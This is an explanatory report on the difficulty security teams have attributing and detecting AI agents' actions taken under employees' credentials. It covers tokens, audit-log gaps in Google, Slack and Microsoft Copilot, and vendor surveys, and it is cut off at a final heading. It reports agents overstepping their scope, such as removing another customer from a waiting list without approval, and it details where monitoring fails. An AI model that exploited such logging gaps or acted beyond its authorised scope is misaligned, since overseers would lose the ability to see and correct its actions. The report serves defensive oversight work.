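# Why security teams learn late of what AI agents do under user credentials

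## How an organization sees what is done under a user's credentials

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, on someone's behalf. In a workplace, it often uses a user credential, which is anything that lets software act as a particular person, such as a password, session cookie, access token or API key. The organization's systems then log the agent's actions under the employee's name. The security team has to work out from those logs what happened, and it often finds out late.

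National cyber agencies now treat this as a distinct risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists accountability among five groups of agent risk. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" when it announced the guidance on 1 May. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it. A log entry with only the user's name would correctly show whose authority the agent used, but it would wrongly attribute the choice of action to the user.

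### Sign-in, sessions and tokens

Suppose an employee asks an agent to gather the quarter's sales figures from a dozen shared files in Google Drive and post a summary to a channel in Slack, the workplace chat service. She signed in at nine that morning with a password and a code from her phone. The agent needs her access to the files and the channel, and it can get that access in several ways.

An agent that operates a web browser can work in one where the user has already signed in. After a sign-in, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a secret string that the browser attaches to every later request. Cookies are the most common way to do this, according to *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute.

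An agent that runs as a separate application usually gets an access token instead. The employee approves a consent screen once, and the service issues the application a string to present in place of her password. The OAuth standard governs this exchange. API keys serve a similar purpose for scripts and command-line tools. Developers often keep such secrets in a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. The sample code in Slack's *Audit Logs API* reads its token from an environment variable. An agent that runs on the employee's laptop under her account can generally read the same file or variable.

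When one of these strings is used, the service doesn't ask her to sign in again or enter another code from her phone. Most of the strings are bearer tokens, which IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, defines as tokens that work for whoever holds them. The service checks only that the string is valid. There is a good reason for this design. NIST observes that people who had to present their credentials continually would find workarounds that defeat the purpose of asking. But NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the person is present. The token can stay valid long after she has left, and so can a refresh token, a longer-lived string that an application trades for new access tokens.

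Session timeouts are only a partial check on an agent. NIST requires services to end a session after a period of inactivity and also after an overall time limit. An agent clicking through web pages presumably resets the inactivity clock, so only the overall limit is sure to bring the employee back to the keyboard. Newer schemes tie the session secret to a key on her device, which makes a stolen cookie much less useful but does not distinguish her from an agent working in her own browser on that device. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* relays a broader warning from NIST that once a service accepts a valid token, many traditional controls lose their effect, even where sign-in requires several factors. The warning is about thieves, but the same mechanism applies to an agent that the employee invited.

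### Impersonation and delegation

The kind of token also affects whose name the service can put on an action. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two arrangements. In impersonation, the agent receives the employee's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from her there, so if it opens a file, Google Drive can attribute the action only to her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative, so Drive could record both the agent and the employee.

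The standard allows delegation through a composite token, which carries information about both the user and the agent. Whoever runs the authorization server decides whether to issue one. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there is still no consistent way to write the agent's name across the common token formats.

Impersonation is common in practice. South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who both work for a company that builds controls for agents, argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that when an agent uses a person's credential, no downstream log can show which of them acted. This claim fits an agent in the employee's browser well enough, but it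 is too broad. When agents connect as applications, Google and Slack record more than the employee's name, though how much more depends on how the agent connects.

### Four records of one task

Suppose the agent has finished and the summary is in the channel. Four kinds of record might now hold some trace of the work.

The sign-in log shows that an employee signed in at nine o'clock. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* explains that Google's version records only the login event, not which system performed it. If the agent worked through her browser, the log has no further entry, because nobody signed in again. If she connected the agent as an application, a separate OAuth token log records the app's name, her name and when she authorized it to access her data.

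Microsoft's identity service, Entra, also logs non-interactive sign-ins, in which an application obtains or renews a token for a user without asking the user for anything. Microsoft says that Entra groups entries with the same application, user, address, status and resource into one row, which an investigator must expand to see the separate times. It also says that for a confidential client (an application that can keep a secret, typically because it runs on a server), the log shows the network address used when the token was first issued. The later request may have come from somewhere else, so the address doesn't reliably show where an agent is running.

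The applications' own audit logs hold the most detail, recording who did what to which resource and when. In Drive, an agent that opens the files through the browser leaves the same view events as the employee would, with her email address as the actor. An agent that reads them through Google's programming interface leaves a different event, "Item content accessed", and Google's *Drive log events* lists fields for the application's name, its ID and the method it called. Because these reads never appear as views or downloads, an analyst who searches only for those events will miss all twelve files.

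Drive's log also has a field named "Impersonation", which is easy to misread. It is true only when an application used domain-wide delegation, which an administrator grants to let an application act for users across the organization. It doesn't show whether an agent was using one employee's browser session or her personal grant. An application's name also reveals less than it seems to. South calls the client ID, the identifier behind that name, uninformative as an agent's identity. The same assistant might have read a file because the employee asked one question about it, or as the fortieth step of a plan she never saw.

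What Slack logs also depends on how the agent uses it. The agent might post its summary through Slack's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists a dedicated event for an AI app sending a message on a user's behalf, and other events for reading a channel or searching messages. If the agent types the same summary into the ordinary Slack window instead, it produces no such MCP event. When Slackbot, the service's built-in assistant, edits a document for someone, the log entry names Slackbot as the acting agent and points to the related chat message, which is close to what an investigator would want.

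Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* describes other limits. Only customers on the Enterprise plan get the audit log. The actor in an entry is always a user account, and any application involved is listed in a separate part of the entry. The log does not give access to message content, so the security team can learn that an AI app posted something without knowing which figures it posted.

Endpoint monitoring is software on laptops and servers that records processes, files and network connections and raises alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists its output first among the logs to collect. What it records in this case depends on where the agent ran. It can record the process and connections of an agent on the employee's laptop, though the process records of coding agents have their own difficulties. If the agent ran on a vendor's servers, it leaves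 hardly anything on the laptop beyond the browser tab where she typed her request.

Network logs are next on that list. The office firewall can record that her laptop connected to Google at 10:04 and how much data moved, but encryption normally hides which file it was. If the agent ran on the vendor's servers, its requests reached Google without crossing the company's network. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly point out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payment service doesn't control which payments it may make, because those details are inside the request.

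The company may have a dozen file entries, one chat entry and a morning sign-in in separate systems, with nothing to link them as one task. The agent's software keeps the request that would explain them in the session transcript, the full record of the agent's prompts, replies and tool calls.

### From the action to someone's understanding of it

Five steps lie between an action and a security team's knowledge of it. A system has to record the action. Software has to collect the record in a place where the team can search it. Somebody, or some rule, has to attribute it, which means establishing which person and which agent stood behind it. Something has to flag it as worth attention. Finally a person has to judge it: decide what it was and whether it was acceptable. Detection delay is the time from the action to the end of that last step, or

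detection delay = time to record + collect + attribute + flag + judge.

Analysts often attribute an action only after an alarm has alerted them to it. This changes the order of the steps but not the total delay, which is the sum of the time each step takes. If a step fails, the delay lasts until someone learns of the action another way, such as through a complaint from a colleague whose file has changed.

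Activity goes unrecorded more often than people outside the field tend to assume. Google says it does not log all activity in Drive, and Slack says its audit log covers only some possible events. For example, Google logs no "Item content accessed" event when Gemini, its own assistant, reads a file that the user already has open in Drive on the web.

A security team gathers and searches logs from many sources in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organization that has connected 10 of its 12 directory servers to its SIEM, so the SIEM does not show what happens on the other two. A chat service or an agent platform that nobody has connected creates the same problem on a larger scale.

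Records also take time to become available. Google's *Data retention and lag times* lists a lag of a couple of minutes for Drive events and a couple of hours for token events. If the employee authorizes a new agent and it reads her files straight away, the security team will probably see the reads well before the authorization. Google adds that, in rare cases, an event may never appear. Google keeps most of these logs for six months, and administrators cannot extend that. After that, a team that has not copied the entries elsewhere can no longer use them to attribute actions.

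To establish who did something and whether it was appropriate, security teams often end up asking the employee. Slack says its audit log cannot show whether an action was appropriate. Elastic, which makes a widely used SIEM, has an alarm for background access to shared files. Its *Microsoft Entra ID SharePoint Access for User Principal via Auth Broker* says that such activity can look unusual and still be authorized, and that if it seems unauthorized, the analyst should, among other things, ask the user whether it was expected. The Australian guidance adds that security teams need the authority to ask staff these questions, which is easy to overlook when an outside firm runs the monitoring. When an agent is involved, the employee's answer may not settle much. For example, she can confirm that she asked for a sales summary but may not know that the agent also opened a folder of salary data.

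### Alarms for unusual behavior

Most automatic flagging relies on a baseline of normal activity that the security team gives the SIEM, which raises an alert when activity departs from it. Someone using a stolen password often triggers alerts by logging in from a strange country, using a new device, or opening files the employee has never touched. The agent in the example does little that would trigger one. It opens files the employee is allowed to open, during her working day, and posts to a channel where she posts, all of which probably fits her normal habits. If something was wrong, it was the choice of file or what the summary disclosed, and the baseline covers neither. The Australian guidance calls a real event that raises no alert a false negative, and warns that teams may come to rely on the absence of alerts.

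Some rules detect new applications rather than unusual behavior. Elastic's *Entra ID User Sign-in with Unusual Client* fires when a user and an application first appear together in the non-interactive sign-in log. It could well fire on the day the employee connects her agent, but it is weak evidence about any later day, because the pairing is no longer new. An agent in her browser has no application ID of its own that could trigger the rule.

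Speed and volume are more promising ways to tell an agent from a person. A person needs several minutes to open a dozen spreadsheets and find the right cells, while software can do it in seconds. Slack's *Anomalous events* describes alarms for more API calls than a browser or an official Slack client would make, for excessive downloads, for tools that can scrape data, and for unexpected clients. Another alarm covers requests from a cloud provider's network, which are unusual for an employee but normal for a hosted agent. An agent told to summarize every channel in the company might well set off one of these alarms. An agent that reads twelve files and sends one message might not, though it could still do harm.

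Lower thresholds would catch more but also raise more false alarms. Event counts are also imprecise, because a single user action in Drive can generate several events, as Google notes for developers. According to the Australian guidance, collecting too much is the more common failing, because teams tire of the alerts and then miss real incidents or respond to them late. The meaning of an alarm also depends on the workplace. Slack points out that a changed client alongside excessive downloads could suggest a scraping tool, but that some organizations allow their users more latitude than others. Customers can reduce unneeded alarms by listing trusted networks. If they list the cloud network on which the agent runs, the agent stops raising address alarms, and so does anything else that connects from there with an employee's token.

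False alarms can also disrupt the employee's work. Slack lets administrators automatically end a user's sessions on all devices after certain anomalies, and this setting is on by default for data scraping. An agent doing legitimate work too quickly could therefore get its user logged out of her phone and laptop. Monitoring sessions more closely also reduces her privacy somewhat. NIST notes that most of the characteristics a service might monitor have privacy implications, and it requires organizations to include the collection and storage of this information in a privacy risk assessment.

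## What surveys say about agents that security staff did not know of

A security team can tune its alarms for an agent only if it knows the agent exists. Most public evidence on how often teams don't know about an agent comes from surveys that security vendors paid for. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit industry association, announced the most quoted of these surveys in April. In it, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year. Over the same period, 65% of the organizations had at least one agent-related incident.

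The Alliance collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who interpreted the answers themselves.

### What the Token Security survey counted

The meaning of the 82% depends on the wording of the question, which the two organizations paraphrase differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) refers to an agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), written for Token Security, makes the stronger claim that somebody created the agent or workflow entirely without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams. An agent that the IT department approved without telling the security team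 might count under the Alliance's wording but not under Simko's. Both versions include "workflows", so some respondents may have counted fixed scripts that call a language model at one step and are not really agents.

Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent found them in software services with built-in automation, and the same share found them in workflows that developers had made. Respondents could evidently name several places, since the figures add up to more than 100%. In most of these places an employee can set up an agent without buying anything, so the IT department sees no contract or invoice that would alert it.

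Few organizations have a routine for removing agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% review agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal decommissioning process and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire their agents. This is a particular problem with user credentials, because a forgotten agent may still hold a working API key or refresh token. If the only colleague who knew about the agent leaves, it becomes unknown to the organization.

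The figures for harm need more care. The Alliance's announcement puts data exposure at 61%, operational disruption at 43% and financial losses at 35%, without saying clearly whether these are shares of all respondents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives the base as organizations that reported incidents. That must be right, because the Alliance adds that no respondent reported zero business impact, and about a third of respondents had no incident to report on. The share of all respondents with data exposure is therefore

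0.65 × 0.61 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. The same conversion gives 28% for disruption and 23% for financial losses. Simko first lists the percentages correctly, as effects on organizations that had an incident, and then writes that six in ten enterprises are experiencing data exposure and one in three are reporting financial losses. On the survey's own numbers, both statements are too high.

### How 68% and 82% can both be true

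Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have reported both high visibility and an unknown agent. The Alliance describes this as misplaced confidence. Its full report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, also gives a milder explanation, that "operational visibility" is different from "complete governance assurance". A team may know enough about its agents to run them day to day without knowing about every one.

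Simple arithmetic supports the milder explanation. Suppose a company has 100 agents, has a 98% chance of knowing about each one, and eventually finds any that it missed. If the chances are independent, the probability that it finds at least one unknown agent is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

This company would see nearly all its agents and still probably belong to the 82%. It would have about a 60% chance of finding two or more, while only 41% of the survey's respondents reported several discoveries.

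Timing could also explain part of the overlap, because respondents reported their current confidence but discoveries from the past year. A company that installed discovery software in the autumn and found forty agents might have had good reason to feel confident in January. A company that never looked would have found nothing and would be among the 18% who reported no discovery.

Some of the confidence is probably still mistaken. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that many security leaders say they have visibility, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They may see the deployments their company approved but miss coding agents on employees' own machines. Apelblat has a product to sell, but the limits of the logs make this plausible. The survey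 can't separate mistaken confidence from the more innocent explanations without data on what share of their agents respondents had missed and when they found them.

Counting agents with software avoids the problem of self-assessment. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that a large American company turned on agent discovery in CrowdStrike's endpoint monitoring in August and found 18,000 active agents, of which it had approved 300. This evidence is still thin, because it covers one customer and CrowdStrike's president used it to open a product launch. If the software counts every installation of a coding assistant separately, a few popular products could account for most of the total. All 18,000 appeared on the first day, so the discovery date doesn't show how long any of them had been running.

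### Unsanctioned agents, scope and traceability

The Cloud Security Alliance ran similar surveys for three other vendors at around the same time. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity management, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Aembit paid for the survey that Baron (2026) wrote up for the Alliance in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers only heads of security. Okta also sells identity software, including a product for agents.

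| Survey | When | Responses | Most relevant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 82% found an agent they had not known of |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 54% have 1–100 unsanctioned agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | September–October 2025 | 285 | 28% can reliably trace agent actions in all environments |
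| Baron for Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 31% have agents that act under a human user's identity |
| Okta | Completed June 2026 | 306 | 47% are confident that they can identify all their agents |

Zenity's 54% and Token Security's 82% measure different things. An unsanctioned agent is one that nobody approved, but the security team may still know about it. Respondents who gave a number were presumably counting the unsanctioned agents they knew about or guessing at the rest. In the same survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

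In the same survey, 53% said that agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said that this never happens. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation broadly, as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access. One example is a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails a supplier to ask for a quote. The email system would allow that message, so it would look like an ordinary email in an access log. Respondents can report only the violations that someone noticed, which depends partly on how clearly someone had stated the agent's limits.

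*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a result from the analyst firm EMA that is twelve percentage points higher than Zenity's. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, calls violations routine for nine in ten organizations. He seems to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", which is broader than the usual meaning of "routine".

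In Zenity's survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in Token Security's survey a few months later. If both samples were random, chance would seldom move either figure by more than about five points, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Incidents may have become more common, but Token Security's question also covered incidents with an "autonomous workflow", and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often agents cause harm.

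Strata's survey has the most cited number on traceability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the full split: 28% of respondents can reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" across all environments, 46% can in only some, 9% can't at all, and 16% are unsure. In its own write-up, Strata replaces "a human or system" with a "human sponsor". The difference matters when agents share a service account, an account for software with no particular person behind it. An investigator who traces an action to such an account has traced it to a system but still doesn't know who asked for it.

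Only 40% of the organizations in Strata's survey had agents in production. Many of the others were running pilots or making plans, so they had little experience tracing a real agent's actions. The 28% is therefore a better measure of readiness than of success in investigations.

In Aembit's survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the context or initiator, but 44% agreed only "somewhat" and 25% agreed strongly. The 25% is close to the 28% in Strata's survey who said they could reliably trace agents' actions everywhere, so the two surveys seem to conflict less than the 69% suggests. Many companies can probably trace some actions in some systems, but ordinary logs often don't record which task an action belonged to.

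Baron's summary overstates one of Aembit's findings. It says that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but in the detailed results, 68% cannot do so *very* clearly. Some of those organizations may still be able to do it fairly well.

### Agents on shared and borrowed credentials

In many organizations, agents use credentials that weren't made for them, though the share varies by survey. In Aembit's survey, 43% of organizations had agents using shared or generic service accounts, and 31% had agents operating under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. In Strata's survey, 35% named shared service accounts. Okta reports that 21% of organizations use shared credentials or broad-permission service accounts to govern agent access.

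Differences in the questions can explain much of the gap. Respondents to Aembit's survey could choose several answers, and one agent on a shared account was enough reason to choose that answer. Okta asked how the organization governs agents' access, which probably led security chiefs to name their main approach. Okta's category also leaves out service accounts with narrow permissions. None of these percentages is a share of agents, so a company with one agent on a shared account counts as much as a company with a thousand.

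The 31% figure comes closest to describing employees whose agents work under their own logins. It may well be too low, because respondents can report only the cases they know about. Okta also found that one in four security chiefs treat agents exactly like human identities, though this could mean giving an agent its own account under the same rules as an employee's.

Respondents tend to report less confidence when the question is stricter. When Okta asked security chiefs whether they could identify *all* the agents in their environment, 47% were confident that they could, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed. In the Alliance's survey, 68% reported high visibility. Okta's national comparisons are weaker evidence, because Americans made up only 14.1% of its 306 respondents, or about 43 people, and a few different answers would noticeably shift the American results.

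### Who pays for the surveys

Each of these surveys supports the case for something its sponsor sells. Token Security's article on the results ends by describing its own discovery and control product, and Strata recommends the kind of gateway it offers. Sponsorship doesn't make the answers false, and the Alliance did publish results that weaken the case for buying these products, such as the 69% who say they can trace actions. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and in how the results are retold, with "human or system" changed to "human sponsor".

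Press coverage adds little independent checking. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) covers two of the surveys and quotes six outside commentators, all from security companies. An academic review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), was more cautious. It excluded vendor marketing and used industry reports only for statistics with no peer-reviewed alternative.

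Respondents also disagree about what an agent is. In Aembit's survey, 63% said that teams within their organization describe agents inconsistently. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced Strata's results, it acknowledged that the reported numbers of agents reflected confusion over what counts as an autonomous agent. A company that counts every automated workflow as an agent will find more unknown agents than one that counts only software able to plan its own steps, even if both run the same systems.

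### How long the unknown agents had been running

No published survey or incident dataset appears to measure the time between an unknown agent's first action and its discovery. The 82% figure doesn't measure it either, because a company that found an agent the day after an employee installed it would give the same answer as one that found an agent after eleven months.

The closest figures cover events other than the discovery of an unknown agent. In Zenity's survey, 58% said that detection and response take five hours or longer, which includes both noticing an incident and dealing with it. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* reports an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent, from a survey of 400 IT and security leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Akeyless' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the 14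 hours as what organizations "estimate". A compromised agent is one that an attacker has taken control of, and the security team may already have known that the agent existed.

Such estimates are probably low, because an agent that nobody has noticed can't be counted in the average. IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives a much longer average of 183 days to identify a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. But the study covers breaches of every kind at 602 organizations, and only about one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The 183-day average therefore doesn't show how long it takes to find agents that employees set up themselves. IBM's study from the year before is slightly more relevant because it looked at unauthorized AI tools. Incidents with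 these tools cost more, likely because they take longer to detect and contain than incidents with authorized ones, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

A company could measure the delay itself by comparing the date an employee first authorized an agent with the date the security team learned of it, if its logs go back far enough. Under Google's six-month limit on logs, an agent found after eight months will seem to be at most six months old unless someone has copied the older entries. The method doesn't work for an agent in the employee's browser, because there is no authorization date.

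## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file access missing from the audit log

A security team may know about an agent and collect its logs but still lack the entry it needs, because the service never recorded the event. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, had a gap of this kind until August 2025. Copilot draws its answers from files and messages that the signed-in employee has permission to open. In some cases it summarized a company file, but the audit log did not show which file it had read.

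Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, noticed this on 4 July 2025. Pistachio sells security training and software that flags suspicious employee behavior. In the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that he was trying to trigger log entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing, and found that they did not always appear.

### What a complete record contains

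According to Microsoft's documentation, the record includes the user, the time and the application where the conversation took place. A field called "AccessedResources" lists every file, email or other item that Copilot used for its answer. For each item, it gives the name, the location, any sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and whether the attempt succeeded. If the employee was using a particular agent, the record can name that too. It includes identifiers for the messages but not their text.

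Unlike the separate file events in the sales-summary example, a complete Copilot record ties the files to the request that led to them.

Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says more specifically that the event did not capture the file's name. Customers therefore probably had an entry that showed an employee had used Copilot but listed no file.

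A Copilot entry with an empty file list looks normal, since an employee who asks Copilot to make an email more polite may not need any file. No other entry in the log would reveal the access either. When Copilot opens a file for someone, Microsoft deliberately does not write the ordinary "file accessed" event that it writes when a person opens one. Korman agrees with that choice, since the employee didn't open the file herself, but it leaves the Copilot entry as the log's only record of the access. An investigator who asked who had read a salary spreadsheet would have had no way to tell that the list of names was incomplete.

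The gap mattered for later investigations. It did not let anyone read more than before, because Copilot has only the employee's own access. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. Even if no alarm goes off at the time, the company would want to prove later what that person took.

The number of incomplete records is unknown. Korman argues that because the gap could occur by accident, any organization that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incorrect log. His evidence is his own experience, and he could not show a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had cut off the older chats. But he came across the gap without trying, which suggests it wasn't very rare.

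### Forty-four days to a fix, and an earlier warning

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on the day he found it. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July. When he went to send more evidence on 10 July, Copilot's behavior had already changed. On 2 August, Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August, 44 days after his report, and that he could publish a day later. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it did not plan to make any disclosure of its own.

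The fix seems to work, based on a single independent check. An Office 365 IT Pros article of 22 August describes asking Copilot to summarize a document under the conditions that had caused the gap, and the audit record listed the files.

Korman then learned that someone else had found the problem first. According to *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology news site heise, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, had described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If Bargury and Korman found the same flaw, as both Korman and heise believe, it was public for about a year before Microsoft closed it. Most customers presumably went on relying on the log during that time, although anyone who had seen the talk could have known to distrust it.

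By the time Korman published, many customers could no longer examine the whole period. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) says Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with the more expensive E5 license. On 18 August 2025, a customer with 180 days of data could look back only to 19 February, so entries from the six months after Bargury's talk were gone unless the customer had copied them elsewhere.

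### Why Microsoft did not tell customers

Korman asked when Microsoft would assign the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it assigns these numbers when "customers need to take action to stay protected". Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Korman pointed out that this was not the company's policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft then told him that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical".

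He concedes that the second answer fits the policy but objects to the policy itself. Under the CVE program's rules, a vendor should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires "action or risk assessment" by others. A customer whose log may be wrong has a risk to assess even if it has nothing to install. For example, a company might use the log to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or as evidence in a lawsuit.

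The rating also had little to do with how much harm this flaw could cause. In its severity table for online services, Microsoft rates most kinds of flaw from low to critical according to the sensitivity of the data they expose, but it rates any bypass of certain logs "important". Under the rule on CVE numbers, such a bypass therefore gets no number unless customers have to act, however sensitive the files were.

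One reason not to announce every repair is that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require no action from them. Microsoft acknowledges this, but it has added a filter to its security guide for those customers. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) also argues for limiting sensitive details until customers have had time to respond. That is a good reason for silence in July but a much weaker one after 17 August, when the fix was in place and a prompt notice would have let customers save their remaining records and reopen any investigation that had relied on the log.

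Microsoft handled an earlier loss of logs differently. In September 2024 it lost some security logs from a period of more than two weeks across several services, including Entra and Sentinel, its SIEM. It told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers. A bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software had interfered with log uploads, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Failed uploads may be easier to trace to particular customers than a blank field in an otherwise normal entry. However, Microsoft did not give Korman that explanation, and it could have sent a general notice to Copilot customers without knowing who was affected.

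### Missing events in Copilot Studio

A few weeks later, researchers found gaps in the log of Copilot Studio, the tool Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. This log should show who changed an agent and how. Some vendors leave agent records out of the company's audit log by design, as Anthropic does with Claude Cowork. Microsoft, however, lists the administrative events it records for Copilot Studio and says it collects them by default for every customer.

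Katie Knowles, a researcher at Datadog, checked that list against a real log in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Datadog sells a SIEM and other monitoring software. Her team created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two types of event related to Copilot Studio, one for the agent's creation and one for general calls to the service. The team waited 24 hours for late events, but none arrived, leaving four documented types missing.

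| Change to the agent | Late August 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must sign in to use it | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Settings for logging its conversations | Missing | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Sharing it with other users | Missing | Logged | No new gap reported |
| Publishing a new version | Missing | Logged | No new gap reported |

The team reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced them within two weeks, rated them "important" and fixed all four by 5 October. It resolved a fifth discrepancy by changing the documentation, on the grounds that the log was working as intended.

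In November, two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, and by mid-January one of the two sometimes appeared. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Knowles' team that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Knowles published on 10 March, both events were still unreliable. These two matter more than the other two because they cover who can reach an agent's data and whether its conversations leave a record. Customers can't rely on either event until their own tests show that it is logged. The searches that Knowles recommends for suspicious changes look for these two events, so an empty result doesn't prove that nobody changed the settings.

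The audit log can also mislabel an event. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) described changing an agent's authentication settings in a test environment and finding the change logged as an icon update. This is one user's test, but if the mistake is common, it could explain some of the entries that seemed to be missing. An alert set for authentication changes would not go off, and an analyst who saw the entry would have little reason to investigate an icon update.

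Some actions are missing from audit logs because the vendor had not yet built the logging. Microsoft (2025) began logging administrators' actions on Copilot agents in its Microsoft 365 admin center, such as deploying and updating them, only between late October and mid-November 2025. Missing entries from before then don't show that administrators took no such actions.

### Entries that exist but never reach the SIEM

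The security team usually searches its SIEM rather than Microsoft's own log, and an entry can get lost between the two. In July 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published a reference sheet on this by threat researcher Lydia Graslie, *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*. Graslie (2026) counts five places where a customer has to configure the collection of Microsoft 365 logs. Each has its own portal, permissions and way of failing, and none checks the others.

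One of these settings is a subscription to the "Audit.General" feed. Without it, the SIEM receives no audit records from Teams, Copilot or Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio. After the August fix, a customer could therefore have complete Copilot entries in Microsoft's log and still have none in the SIEM, where its analysts look. Entra's sign-in logs reach the SIEM only if someone has configured a separate setting.

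It is harder to notice when a connection only partly works. OfficeActivity, the table many teams use to search Microsoft 365 events, covers roughly 40% of the activity in the full audit log by default, according to Graslie. The share varies by company, depending on which services staff use. An analyst who opens the table sees plenty of recent entries from email and shared files, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing.

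Log collection can also break long after it was set up correctly. Graslie's newsletter *Control Plane* (2026) describes a case from December 2025. It involved a sign-in method in which the user connects another device by typing a short code into a browser. Attackers abuse this method to obtain tokens, so security teams have alarms for it. Researchers Grégoire Clermont and Pierre-Antoine Duchange noticed that the field marking these sign-ins had almost vanished from their customers' logs, although the sign-ins had continued. Clermont then found that the field was missing from one of Microsoft's log pipelines but still present in another. Any alarm that relied on the first pipeline had stopped working without producing an error.

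### Testing logs with planned actions

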